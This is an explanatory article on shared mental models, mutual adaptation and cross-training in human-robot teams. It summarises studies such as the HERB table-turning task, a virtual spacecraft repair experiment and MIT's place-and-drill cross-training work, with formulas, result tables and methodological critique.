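# Shared Mental Models and Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Teams

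## What are shared mental models and mutual adaptation?

A person and a robot working on the same job have to anticipate each other, and research on how they do this uses two main ideas. A team has a shared mental model when its members have similar or compatible understandings of the task, the team and who does what. In mutual adaptation, both partners change strategy in response to each other, whereas in one-way adaptation only one of them changes, usually the robot.

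The usual example is carrying a table. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a person moving one out of a room with HERB, a mobile robot that can grip and move objects. They first have to turn the table, which they can do so that the robot faces either the door or back into the room. Facing the door is better because HERB's forward-facing sensor has a clear view of the exit only from that position. A newcomer has no way of knowing this and may well start turning the table the other way, and the table does not move while the two push in opposite directions.

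HERB "prefers" the door-facing finish only in the sense that its designers gave that finish a higher score. Experimenters have influenced the human preference too. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) wanted people to start an online version of the task with the worse plan. They told participants that the table was already turned slightly in that direction, which made the worse finish look closer.

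### From one person's mental model to a team's

A mental model is a person's or machine's internal picture of how something works, which they use to explain and predict it. The person at the table has a mental model of HERB, perhaps that a robot can go through a door either way round, but that model is wrong in one detail that matters.

People deliberately keep their mental models simple, so the models are usually wrong in some way. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the theory, repeats the psychologist Donald Norman's example of people who press a calculator's "clear" key many more times than they need to. The habit always clears the calculator, even though it is based on a mistaken idea of how the machine works.

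The idea of a mental model goes back at least to 1943, when Kenneth Craik wrote of "small-scale models" of reality. Johnson-Laird developed it into a theory in the early 1980s. Research on training teams then extended the idea from individuals to groups, above all *Shared mental models in expert team decision making* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, 1993). To explain why expert crews coordinate quickly and with little discussion, this research proposed that members who picture the task and each other in similar ways can predict what a teammate is about to need and supply it unasked.

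Some evidence for shared mental models predates the theory. In *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness*, Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas cite a 1952 study of B-29 bomber crews in training. Each crew member took a multiple-choice exam on the duties of seven others, and the crews that scored better were also rated higher for their work as crews. Stout and colleagues call this indirect support, which seems right, since quick learners might do well at both. Later experiments measured the models themselves. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000) linked both task and team models to the results of 56 student pairs in a flight-combat simulation.

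Cannon-Bowers and her co-authors proposed that each team member carries as many as four models. At the table they would look something like this:

- The task model covers what the team has to do and what might go wrong: the table must leave the room, and it can leave in two orientations.
- The equipment model covers how the machinery works, here the fact that HERB senses what is in front of it.
- The team model covers what one's teammates are like. This person digs in; this robot gives way after a while.
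- The team interaction model covers roles and communication: who leads the turn, and whether a shove counts as a signal.

Later authors often fold these into two, a task model and a team model.

### What has to match

*Measuring Team Knowledge* (Cooke, Salas and colleagues, 2000) points out that "shared" is an awkward word, because it can mean held in common, like a belief, or divided up, like a dessert. Teams share knowledge in both ways. A nurse and a surgeon need some facts in common, but the nurse does not need to know everything the surgeon knows. In an example from Stout and colleagues, the pilot of a two-seat fighter need not understand how the navigator's radar works, but should know when the radar scope lacks a crucial piece of flight information, so as to pass it to the navigator. Their understanding of the task has to be compatible, so that each person's behaviour makes sense to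 the other. Complete overlap could even do harm, because it wastes the division of labour and, Cooke and colleagues add, carries a risk of groupthink.

Teammates can have similar models that are both wrong. Suppose the person and the robot both treat the room-facing turn as the right one. They predict each other perfectly and turn the table smoothly, but HERB then heads towards a door it cannot properly detect. To measure similarity, researchers compare teammates' answers to the same questions with each other. To measure accuracy, they compare those answers with a correct answer or an expert's. Some theorists leave accuracy out of the definition of a shared mental model. That is fine for a pure convention, such as which side to pass on in a corridor, because any rule works if everyone follows it. But accuracy matters when turning the table, because the sensor's field of view stays the same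 whatever the teammates agree on.

Mental models are also long-lasting. Cooke and colleagues distinguish them from a team's situation model, which is its running understanding of what is happening now. For example, a team's mental model includes the fact that HERB sees only forwards, while its situation model includes the fact that HERB has just pushed clockwise for the second time, which will be out of date within seconds. A team can have excellent mental models and still lose track of the current situation.

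A 2010 analysis by Jonker and colleagues redefined shared mental models so that people and software agents could be treated alike. Under their definition, two teammates share a model to the extent that they give the same answers about the task and team. This makes sharing a relation between teammates, but *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* found that later projects described a shared mental model as something a single robot possesses. Even if a robot has a detailed model of its human partner, nobody knows whether anything is shared until someone compares that model with what the person believes. This comparison is difficult because researchers have to infer the person's beliefs from behaviour or answers to questions, so they are using their own model of what the person believes.

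### How a robot plans around a partner

Engineers write the task as a decision problem so that a robot can act on these ideas. The state, x, describes where the table is and how far it has turned. At each step the robot takes an action a_R and the person takes an action a_H, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. For instance, if the robot and the person push in opposite directions, the table stays where it was.

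A reward function, R(x, a_R, a_H), scores states or actions, and the robot picks actions to raise the total score. A policy, π, is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. Planning means searching for the robot policy with the highest expected total, where later rewards count for less:

R(0) + γR(1) + γ²R(2) + …

The number in brackets is the time step, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In their simulations of the table task, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues set γ at 0.9 and the reward at 20 for finishing with the robot facing the door, 15 for finishing the other way and 0 for everything else. A reward of 20 that arrives two steps late is worth 20 × 0.9², or 16.2, which is more than an immediate reward of 15. Three steps late, it is worth only 14.6. The robot therefore gains from a standoff over the table if it gets the higher reward within two steps, but not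 if it takes longer.

The total depends on what the person does, and the robot does not know the person's policy. To simplify the problem, roboticists assume that the person follows one of a few modes, which are joint strategies the team could use to complete the task. The table task has two modes, clockwise and counter-clockwise. Roboticists then describe the person by a single number, adaptability (α), which is the probability that the person switches to the robot's mode after seeing it. It ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches almost at once.

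The robot cannot see α, and in other tasks it cannot see the partner's goal either. A partially observable decision process is a planning model in which the robot acts while keeping probabilities over the facts it cannot see. These probabilities are its belief, b, which it updates after each action the person takes. Pushing the table may turn it, and also shows the robot whether the person will go along. The most informative push may also be the one that stalls the team, so the planner has to weigh information against progress on the task.

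### Following, insisting and adapting

Engineers could build HERB to follow, working out which way the person wants to turn the table and helping them do it. This is one-way adaptation, and it is enough for many jobs. But people sometimes want the worse plan, as the newcomer at the table does, and a robot that only follows will help them carry it out.

A robot that insists has the opposite fault. It always pushes towards the door-facing finish, whatever the person does. The team gets the better result if the person yields, but otherwise the table stays where it is. Even a person who yields may trust the robot less afterwards. In pilot studies, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues found that several participants wanted to impose their own preference, and that when the robot would not adapt, people lost trust in it and hesitated to work with it again.

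A mutually adaptive robot uses one policy for both partners who will switch plans and partners who won't. It starts by pushing for the better plan and observes how the person responds. If the person seems willing to switch, the robot keeps pushing for that plan. If the person seems unwilling, the robot helps with the plan it scores lower, because finishing the task that way is better than not finishing it. For example, carrying a table out of a room in the less preferred orientation is better than leaving it stuck inside. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports experiments in which such robots improved team performance over robots that only followed, with comparable trust ratings.

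All three designs can be described with the same model. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applies the same mathematics to shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot and the robot adds its own corrections. If α is fixed at 0, the robot plans as if people never change their minds, and when both goals have equal costs, it follows the person. If α is fixed at 1, the robot plans as if people always change their minds, so it always goes to the goal it scores highest. The adaptive robot does not fix α in advance.

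Mutual adaptation does not depend on any one model. In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025), the robot leads a joint carrying task by default while keeping a running measure of the person's "stubbornness". When the person's preferred path conflicts with the robot's plan and the measure passes a threshold, the robot follows instead.

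The human and the robot can adapt to each other without having equal influence, though. The designers decide which plan is better, and the robot gives way when its calculation favours doing so. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues explicitly assume that the door-facing goal is optimal, which is reasonable for a robot with a forward-facing sensor. But a person with a bad shoulder might have an equally good reason to turn the other way, and a reward function with only two numbers can't account for that.

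Researchers also use terms loosely. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) reviewed work on people and artificial agents that learn from or adapt to each other in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, and found authors using "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably. About 6 per cent of the work they classified involved adaptation in only one direction. A paper with "mutual adaptation" in its title may describe a robot adjusting to a person who doesn't change.

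If mutual adaptation succeeds, the partners' behaviour converges on one joint plan that each can predict, but a team can converge on a worse plan as easily as on a better one.

### Three things that go by the name of alignment

Writers on human-robot teams also speak of "alignment", and they mean at least three things by it.

Researchers sometimes use "shared mental model" to mean coordination, where each partner can predict the other. Partners can do this even when they disagree about which way to turn. For example, a person may know that the robot HERB will push clockwise twice and then yield, while HERB has correctly inferred that the person will not yield.

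Task alignment is agreement between a person and a robot on the goal and plan of their current task. They can agree, for example, that the robot should face the door, and still coordinate badly because each waits for the other to lift.

Value alignment requires much more. The robot's objective must match what the person values, including in situations that never came up in the task. HERB's reward function assigns a value to each finish and zero to everything else, so it doesn't account for a gouged door frame or a trapped hand. The person cares about both, but could carry many tables with HERB before anyone noticed the difference.

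The literature does not clearly separate the different meanings of "alignment". *Explainable Decision Support and Justification for Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, a workshop talk, uses "aligned" for models of the shared task and of each agent's role in it, which is close to the older idea of a shared mental model. *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability* uses "alignment" for both robot values and robot behaviours. In *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) use "values" to mean the relative importance of several goals within a task. This goes beyond agreeing on a plan, but it excludes anything outside the task.

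The most prominent recent use of "alignment" is in "Human-robot teams depend on alignment", an article in *Nature Electronics* by a group under Dana Kulić, a robotics professor at Monash University. CSIRO (2026), Australia's national science agency and a partner in the work, summarised the article in August. In the article, alignment means a shared and up-to-date understanding of each teammate's capabilities and limitations, of the task and situation, and of roles and timing, which is mostly coordination. Because this understanding must be up to date, it is closer to Cooke's situation model than to the lasting knowledge of the 1993 theory. A team that is aligned at the start of a shift may not be an hour later, because a robot's abilities can vary a great deal with context, the people around it differ in expertise and priorities, and conditions change during the job.

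Even here, the meaning of "alignment" shifts. David Howard, who leads CSIRO's robotic design and interaction group, speaks in the same release of "alignment towards common goals", which is task alignment. His phrase presupposes that common goals exist. According to *M.I.L.E* (2026), an IEEE RO-MAN robotics workshop held that same month, the field habitually makes this assumption, but alignment in natural settings is often partial, uncertain or changing.

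Kulić's group does not recommend more communication as the remedy for poor alignment. Messages take attention, and a robot that reports everything it does adds to its partner's workload, so the right information has to reach the right teammate at the right moment. Nobody can yet say very precisely which information that is or how much alignment a given job needs. The group next plans to look for better ways to measure alignment and to tell when a lack of it hurts the team.

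## Does a shared mental model improve a human-robot team?

The best evidence that shared mental models help comes from all-human teams. Across dozens of studies, teams whose members have more similar models have tended to perform better, though the link is modest. There is less evidence on human-robot teams, and in the most detailed experiment the robots shared a model with each other but not with the person.

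### What human teams show

*The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* studied 56 pairs of students in a flight simulator. Each student separately rated how closely the concepts in a grid were related, and a network program compared the two students' ratings. Pairs with more similar ratings, whether about the task or the team, went on to work together better and get better results. Once the researchers accounted for how well a pair worked together, similarity had no remaining link with the results, which fits the theory that shared models help by improving teamwork.

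*Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) pooled 23 studies covering 1,511 teams. After correcting for imprecise measurement, it found a correlation of .33 between the similarity of teammates' models and the team's performance, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. The correlation between similarity and team process, which includes planning, coordinating and backing each other up, was .22.

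A correlation of .33 is useful but not large. Suppose you split teams in half by how similar their models were, and again by how well they performed. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 61 of every 100 teams in the more similar half would also be in the better-performing half, compared with 50 by chance. Unpublished studies that found no effect probably don't explain the result, since the researchers estimate that it would take 106 of them to pull the performance correlation down to .05.

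The link with process is shakier, and it depends heavily on how researchers measured the models:

| How researchers drew out the models | Correlation with process | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Rating how closely concepts are related | .27 | .23 |
| Concept maps or card sorting | .17 | .31 |
| Questionnaires with rating scales | −.05 | .39 |

The bottom row is odd because questionnaires predict performance but not teamwork. If shared models help a team by improving its teamwork, a measure that predicts performance should predict teamwork too. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus explain this by separating the content of knowledge from its structure. A questionnaire records what people know or think, but not how they connect one thing to another, and they suggest that coordination depends on those connections. They may be right, but the questionnaire figure for process comes from only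 five studies, which disagree widely, and they themselves warn against fine comparisons between methods until there is more data.

Their analysis also left out studies that only compared team members with an expert, so the .33 applies to similarity and does not show how much an accurate model helps. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* describes a field study of 71 military combat teams in which Lim and Klein (2006) found that both similarity and accuracy were associated with better performance. The review also notes that other studies found only a marginal effect of accuracy.

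A larger update, *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017), pooled 128 studies of "team cognition", a wider category that also includes knowing which teammate knows what. Having similar or accurate models correlated at .39 with performance and .32 with process. Knowing who knows what correlated at .29 with performance and .44 with process. In the same group's first analysis, in 2010, knowing who knows what had the stronger link with both. All of these correlations were positive in both analyses.

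Knowing who knows what may be the more practical aim for a human-robot team. The person carrying the table does not have to understand HERB's sensor if they know to trust HERB about the door.

The 2010 analysis also found that team cognition explained 7 per cent of the variation in performance beyond what process and cohesion (how attached members feel to the team) explained. This seems to conflict with the flight-simulator result, in which process accounted for the whole effect. Either shared knowledge helps in some way that measures of teamwork miss, or those measures are too crude.

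Correlations also don't establish the direction of cause. Good models may produce good teamwork, but teams that talk and plan well will also develop more similar models. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus treat each as influencing the other. Engineers need to know how deliberately giving a team a shared model affects its work. This is easier to test with robots because a programmer can switch sharing on or off.

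### Writing down a team model for a robot

People form models of their teammates without trying, but engineers have to decide what goes into a robot's. *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (Gervits, Thurston and colleagues, 2020) used a 2017 framework that stores the team model as logical statements. For example, at(R2, Beta) means that robot 2 is in area Beta, and believes(R1, at(R2, Beta)) means that robot 1's software has stored that statement as true. "Believes" is only a label for a stored entry, which may be out of date.

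The framework has room for several kinds of entry:

- what each team member can do, can perceive and tends to do;
- what each member currently knows, is aiming at and is doing, and how tired or overloaded they are;
- who outranks whom, and what each member must, may or may not do;
- what each activity and piece of equipment is for;
- who has which role.

Rules then change the entries as things happen. If one member proposes a goal and another accepts it, the software records that both now believe the second member has that goal. Other rules turn entries into behaviour. For example, a robot whose model marks a person as overloaded does not give that person another job. The framework's main example is an imagined disaster in which a paramedic in a heavy protective suit has to treat a casualty whom a robot has found. Without a team model, the robot asks for help and leaves the paramedic to sort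 out the supplies. With one, it takes account of the heat and the suit and has another robot bring the supplies.

This was a written scenario, not an experiment, and it depends on the entries being correct. The framework assumes that teammates are truthful, so a robot normally stores what a teammate tells it, including honest mistakes. In the 2020 experiment, the robots rejected a report only if it conflicted with something they had already stored as true.

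Keeping the model consistent is much easier among robots than between robots and people. When two robots' entries conflict, the software can keep the more recent one, or delete both and treat the matter as unknown. It can also have both robots read from a single store. Software can't edit a person's mental model this way, so the person has to hear or see the new information and take it in.

In an early trial with simulated agents, *Shared Mental Models to Support Distributed Human-Robot Teaming in Space*, by Gervits, Fong and Scheutz, tested whether a framework for shared mental models was worth building. The researchers programmed the agents to behave as if they already had the framework. People acted as ground operators supervising two free-flying robots on an empty spacecraft, and the team had to find tools and shut off damaged wall panels before a repair crew of robots arrived. Teams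 whose agents shared information did better and worked more efficiently, but the operators did not report a lighter workload.

### The spacecraft experiment

In their 2020 study, Gervits and colleagues implemented the framework in working robot software, though the robots' bodies were still virtual. Each participant stood in a virtual-reality room and played an astronaut orbiting Mars. The main job was to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover on the surface called out the coordinates of one location every minute.

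Meanwhile, fuel tubes in the ship's three wings kept breaking. Only the two robots could enter the hallways where the tubes were, but they could not repair a tube until it was switched off, which only the person could do.

All the robots followed the same rules. A robot checked its wing for damaged tubes, went to the worst one and repaired it if it was off. If the tube was on, the robot told the person and moved to the next one. When there was nothing left to do, it went to another wing where its stored entries showed no robot. The person could override these rules with a spoken command.

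In one condition, both robots used the same knowledge store, so each had the other's current position and a record of which tubes the other had repaired. In the other condition, each robot had its own store and could not contact its partner. Participants in both conditions could also pass on this information by talking, for example by telling robot 1 that robot 2 was moving to Alpha.

The researchers analysed data from 26 of the 36 participants, 13 in each condition. The main score multiplied the length of the run by accuracy on the map. A longer run was better because runs ended soonest when nobody dealt with the tubes.

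| Measure | Separate stores | Shared store |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 5.60 | 9.51 |
| Length of run | 516 seconds | 689 seconds |
| Accuracy on the map | 63% | 81% |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% |
| Average time to repair a tube | 160 seconds | 138 seconds |
| Reported workload | 4.24 | 4.12 |

The first four differences were statistically significant and the last two were not. The gap in scores was large, at more than one standard deviation. Ten of the 13 people working with the shared store earned a performance bonus, compared with four of the 13 in the other group. The robots interpreted about half of the spoken instructions correctly in both groups, so the people with the shared store weren't simply better at talking to robots.

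Robots with separate stores wasted time because they often went to a wing where their partner already was or had just finished, and each move between wings took about 30 seconds. When a participant asked which tubes were damaged, these robots could list only the ones they had found themselves, while a robot with the shared store could also list its partner's. Participants could have made up for this by passing information between the robots, but most were too busy with the map.

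The result is good evidence that robots working for the same person should share their information. It is weaker evidence for shared mental models in the sense used in research on human teams. The software stored nothing about what the person knew or wanted, and the researchers did not compare the person's understanding of the situation with the robots' information about it. They suggest that fuller answers from the robots brought the two closer together, but participants whose robots used the shared store did not rate their own awareness of the situation any higher.

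The comparison was also stark, between robots with current information about each other and robots with almost none. Gervits and colleagues point out that neither robot sent messages to the other, so the benefit did not come from communication in the usual sense. That is true of the software, but robots that radioed their positions to each other might have done just as well.

The researchers dropped eight people who they said had not followed instructions, because their runs were very short or their map accuracy was zero. But run length and map accuracy are what the study set out to compare. With only 13 people left in each group, I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

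The group next planned software that tracks the beliefs of every team member, including the person, and chooses actions that align those beliefs. A robot using it could be proactive in a way the 2020 robots were not. For example, it could mention a broken tube only if the astronaut had not noticed it.

### When communication is scarce

Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2020) came closer to testing a model shared between the two sides of a team. Pairs carried out a simulated urban search and rescue in Minecraft. People appear to have played both parts, with one partner standing in for the robot. One partner had a restricted view of the environment and an inaccurate map, and the experimenters told the other partner about these limits in only some teams. They also let some teams talk normally and limited one partner in the rest to three words at a time.

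Teams did better with normal language and when the partner knew about the bad map. When the partner did not know, the person with the map reported a higher workload. In the spacecraft experiment, sharing left workload unchanged. The difference makes sense, because a person whose partner knows the map is wrong does not have to explain or correct every misunderstanding. In the spacecraft, any effort people saved seems to have gone into doing more of the job.

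The teams that shared a model and spoke normally also behaved more predictably. But Demir and colleagues found that a team could be too unpredictable or too predictable, the latter perhaps because a team that always does the same thing adjusts badly to unexpected events.

In theory, a shared mental model should matter most when teammates can say little to each other, since a team that can talk freely has another way to coordinate. If HERB can tell the newcomer that its sensor has to face the door, the newcomer does not need to know this beforehand. What the person already understands about HERB matters much more if the room is too noisy for speech or the robot has no voice.

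Participants in the spacecraft experiment had an open voice channel but hardly used it to keep the robots informed. Even with good equipment, a team may communicate little if its members are too busy. A shared model should therefore be most useful where people are busy, where messages are slow or unreliable, and where waiting for an answer hurts the team's performance. It may not be worth building for two people and a robot unpacking boxes with no time pressure.

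### How researchers measure what a team shares

Human-team studies usually measure how similar people's models are and whether that similarity correlates with success. Robot experiments tend to set up a team so that it should share a model, then measure success. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* criticizes many experiments for never checking whether the team did share a model. In one, for instance, the researchers treated giving people shared displays as equivalent to giving them a shared model of the task.

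The vocabulary makes this question harder to answer. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues recall that the 2010 analysis found more than 50 terms for forms of team cognition. Some researchers also claim to have found a person's mental model when they have only recorded what the person knew at that moment.

Every way of measuring the models themselves misses something.

In the similarity ratings method, each person rates how closely related two concepts are, for every pair on a list. A list of n concepts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 concepts need 45 ratings and 20 need 190. A program such as Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network by keeping the strongest links, then measures how far two people's networks overlap. Suppose one person links "sensor" to "door" and "turn", while the other links it only to "turn". They share one of two links, so their overlap for that concept is one half.

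The method measures how closely people relate concepts, but not why. Two people might both rate "sensor" and "door" as closely related, one because the sensor must face the door and the other because it must face away. Their networks would be identical, but they would push the table in opposite directions.

In concept mapping and card sorting, people arrange ideas or actions into a diagram or an order. This is a good way to find out whether teammates expect the same sequence of steps. But the researcher normally chooses the cards, and if none of them mentions a sensor, the researcher won't discover that a teammate has misunderstood it. Letting people describe the task in their own words avoids this problem. That approach had the highest correlation with performance in the 2010 analysis, at .56, but the figure is based on only two studies with a total of 47 teams.

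Questionnaires are quick and easy to score, but they reveal little about how a person's ideas fit together. Some measure whether people think they understand each other, which can differ from whether they do. With probe questions, the experimenter freezes a simulation in the middle of the task and asks, for example, where the other robot is. The answer shows what the person is aware of at that moment, but it is only indirect evidence of their lasting mental model.

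Questioning people can also change what they think. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* gives the example that asking an operator how trustworthy an AI is may make the operator more suspicious of it.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus point out that shared models probably matter most in emergencies, combat and medicine, where these methods are hardest to use because people have no time for tasks like sorting cards. It is also unclear what counts as a good score, since team members with different jobs should not give identical answers to everything. Some researchers therefore test each person only on their own role, or only on their teammates' roles. Scores on teammates' roles tend to rise as teams gain experience and as their performance improves.

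**Dialogue analysis.** Listening to what a team says avoids interrupting it. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026), in *Are you with me?*, studied 20 pairs of people, with no robots, who had to find and photograph targets in a video game. One partner had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far. The other had powerful binoculars but no descriptions. A language model followed the conversation, updated a record of what each partner believed and looked for four kinds of mismatch:

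- a contradiction, where one partner believes something and the other believes the opposite;
- an omission, where one partner's model lacks something the other believes;
- a false belief, which conflicts with the known facts;
- an unsupported belief, which nothing confirms or rules out.

The model detected 1,447 mismatches in a little over ten hours of play, or more than two a minute. Most were omissions, and false and unsupported beliefs were rare. Many pairs contradicted each other less as play went on, but pairs that left things out early tended to keep doing so.

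The researchers also tried to predict each pair's mismatches in the fourth and last level of the game by averaging those in the first three. The correlation between prediction and result was .56. They are rightly cautious about this, since it may only mean that some pairs always have more mismatches than others. Their evidence that mismatches hurt performance is weaker still, because they compared only two teams, which is too few to show a relationship. The team with fewer mismatches scored 8 out of 19 on finding targets, and the other scored 5.

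A more basic problem with counting omissions is that a transcript shows only what people say, and teammates who understand each other well often leave things unsaid. Some gaps also reflect a sensible division of labour, as when the fighter pilot does not know how the navigator's radar works. If a system treated every gap as a fault, it would constantly interrupt good teams, so it would have to work out which gaps matter for what the team is about to do.

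Some robotics researchers avoid asking or listening altogether and track convergence with entropy, a measure of how uncertain one partner's next action is.

### Comparing a person's model with a machine's

Comparing a person's mental model with a robot's is easier when the robot is like those in the spacecraft experiment, because anyone can read the entries in its database. Learning the person's model still requires asking questions, and Jonker's definition suggests asking the robot the same ones, such as which finish is better or who will give way if the two push in opposite directions. The answers can be compared even though one comes from a brain and the other from a database, as long as there is a sound way to tell whether they mean the same thing.

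This kind of agreement is only as informative as the questions used to measure it. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a person's mental model, a machine's stored representation, and whether the two partners' actions fit together. Any one of these can be sound while another is not. Partners can act compatibly for different reasons, or read the same plan and interpret it differently.

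Lindley and her co-authors at Microsoft Research write about software agents in office and scientific work, but the problem they describe also applies to robots: information can remain stored after it stops being relevant. Suppose HERB and the newcomer both have "face the door" as the plan, so a comparison of their plans would show perfect agreement. Then somebody blocks that door. The newcomer sees at once that the plan is pointless, but HERB's entry remains until something changes it.

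Giving a machine more background information does not reliably help. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which files of background context made AI agents more expensive to run but did not generally make them more successful. They also note that language models tend to respond as if they share common ground with people, where a human speaker would check for it.

Questions about changed circumstances reveal more about whether a person and a robot share a mental model than questions about the current plan. After some practice, the newcomer and HERB will both answer that the table should be turned so that the robot faces the door. If an engineer then moves the sensor to HERB's back, a person who understood why the robot faced the door will want to turn the table the other way. But if HERB's model consists only of a score of 20 for one final orientation and 15 for the other, HERB will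 keep pushing as before.

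## How can a person and a robot learn a joint plan by swapping roles?

In cross-training, team members learn each other's jobs, often by temporarily swapping places. Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah, then both at MIT, adapted this method to train a person and a robot together. In their main experiment, when people swapped roles with a robot, it ended up mostly doing what they expected. They also trusted the robot more than did people who had trained it by rewarding it. But the two groups did not differ on whether they and the robot had worked towards agreed goals.

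### Cross-training in human teams

Cross-training has three levels of depth. In positional clarification, someone explains a teammate's job to you. In positional modelling, you watch the teammate do it. In positional rotation, you do it yourself. The newcomer at the table could hear that HERB needs to see the door, watch HERB go through one, or steer HERB backwards towards a door and discover that its sensor shows only the room.

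*The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness* (Marks, Sabella and colleagues, 2002) reports two experiments on simulated tasks, one with 45 teams and one with 49. In both, cross-training helped teammates develop a shared model of how the team works together. Coordination explained the link between shared models and performance, which agrees with the flight-simulator study of student pairs. The results were inconsistent on how deep the training has to go, so a team might not need full rotation.

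Rotation does not help in every situation. *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning* (1998) tested 40 three-person teams on a simulated radar task. Rotation was effective when jobs depended heavily on each other, but cross-training mattered only when the workload was high. *Testing three team training strategies in intact teams* (2007), a meta-analysis, concluded that the most useful part of team training was probably practice at changing how the team coordinates and at working with less communication.

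Swapping roles may therefore not be the best training for every human team. It has another advantage when the partner is a robot, because a person who does the robot's job also shows the robot how they want it done.

### How the robot learns from a swap

*Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) uses a small assembly task in which the person places screws in three positions and the robot drills them. Even in a task this small, some people want to place every screw before the robot starts, while others want the robot to drill each screw as soon as it is in.

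They modeled the robot's side of the task as a decision problem like the one for the table, but without the person as a separate decision-maker. The person's choices affect the problem only through T(x, a_R, x′), the probability that the workbench goes from state x to state x′ when the robot takes action a_R. The reward function, R(x, a_R), scores the robot's own actions. The robot's model of the person's role is therefore T, and its model of its own role is the policy it computes from T and R.

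In the forward phase, each partner does their normal job. The robot follows its current policy, records what happens and updates T by counting. The designer starts the count with some imaginary observations, which stand for what people usually do. Suppose there are ten, split evenly between the person placing screw B or screw C next. If the person then places B, the probability of B rises from 5/10 to 6/11, or about 0.55. With only two imaginary observations, it would have risen to 2/3. A large starting count suits a designer who is confident about how a new worker will behave, but it makes the robot slower to learn the habits of a worker who is different.

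**Rotation phase.** The partners swap, and the person drills. The software takes each drilling action as an example of what the robot should do in that state, and raises its reward by a fixed amount, r:

R(x, a) ← R(x, a) + r

Suppose that, with one screw in place, waiting scores 5, drilling scores 0, and r is 10. If the person drills right away, drilling then outscores waiting. If r were only 2, the robot would need to see this several times before changing its policy.

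Meanwhile the robot places the screws, drawing each move at random from the probabilities in T. The person watches the robot act out its model of their habits, and may change their behaviour as a result. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) looked at data from 18 people who had swapped roles on this task. The robot's moves in the person's role matched the person's own 88 per cent of the time.

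The robot replans by computing a new policy from the updated T and R, and the cycle starts again. Training takes place in a virtual environment because practising with a real robot on an assembly line or in space can cost too much.

### Measuring uncertainty and similarity

To find out whether the two partners' models were converging, Nikolaidis and Shah calculated the entropy rate, which measures the robot's uncertainty about what the person will do next:

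H = −Σₓ μ(x) Σₓ′ T(x, π(x), x′) log T(x, π(x), x′)

The inner sum is the uncertainty in one state, given the robot's action π(x). The outer sum averages this uncertainty over the states, weighting each state x by μ(x), the share of time the team spends in it in the long run. For π, the researchers used the robot actions that the person said they preferred after training.

In a state where the person can only place screw B or screw C, the robot's uncertainty is greatest, at 1 bit (using logarithms to base 2), when it gives each action a probability of 0.5. The uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and to zero if the robot is certain. A team that split its time equally between a 50–50 state and a 90–10 state would have an entropy rate of about 0.73 bits.

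They also measured similarity, the share of the robot's actions that match what the person expects. After training, each participant went through the task on a screen and chose the drilling action they wanted at each step. If the robot's policy matches their choices on two screws out of three, similarity is 0.67.

### The place-and-drill experiment

Nikolaidis and Shah recruited 36 people at MIT. Each person described how they liked to do the task, and the researchers then gave the robot a starting policy that clearly conflicted with that preference. For example, if someone wanted the robot to drill each screw immediately, the robot started with a policy of waiting until all the screws were placed.

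The researchers randomly assigned people to cross-train with the robot or train it with rewards. People in the reward group placed the screws in every round and marked each robot action as good, neutral or bad. Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, turned these marks into a policy. After three rounds of virtual training, everyone did the task with the real robot, an industrial arm called Abbie.

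| Measure | Cross-training | Training by rewards | People counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.96 | 0.75 | 36 |
| Time when both were moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s | 20 |
| Time the person sat idle | 7.19 s | 10.17 s | 20 |
| Time the robot sat idle | 4.61 s | 9.22 s | 20 |
| "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (out of 5) | 3.84 | 2.82 | 36 |
| "Abbie does not understand how I am trying to execute the task" (out of 5) | 1.89 | 3.24 | 36 |

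All of these differences were statistically significant. The entropy rate also fell further in the cross-training group, but this result leaves out eight of the 36 participants, who changed their preference along the way. The measure assumes that a person has one fixed preference, which is a reason to exclude them, but the result therefore applies only to people who stuck to a plan.

The timing results come from 20 people, all of whom liked to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the previous one. The researchers chose this group because idle time depends heavily on strategy. Someone who wants the robot to wait until every screw is in place will spend little time moving alongside it. But people who like to overlap their work also have the most to gain from a robot that drills at the right moment, so the benefit may be smaller for everyone else. The small sample also makes the size of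 the effect uncertain.

Nikolaidis and Shah report that cross-training increased the time when both partners were moving by 71 per cent and cut human idle time by 41 per cent. The first figure matches their data, but the second does not, because a fall from 10.17 seconds to 7.19 is a cut of 29 per cent. The 41 per cent seems to come from the reverse comparison, since people who had used rewards waited 41 per cent longer than people who had cross-trained.

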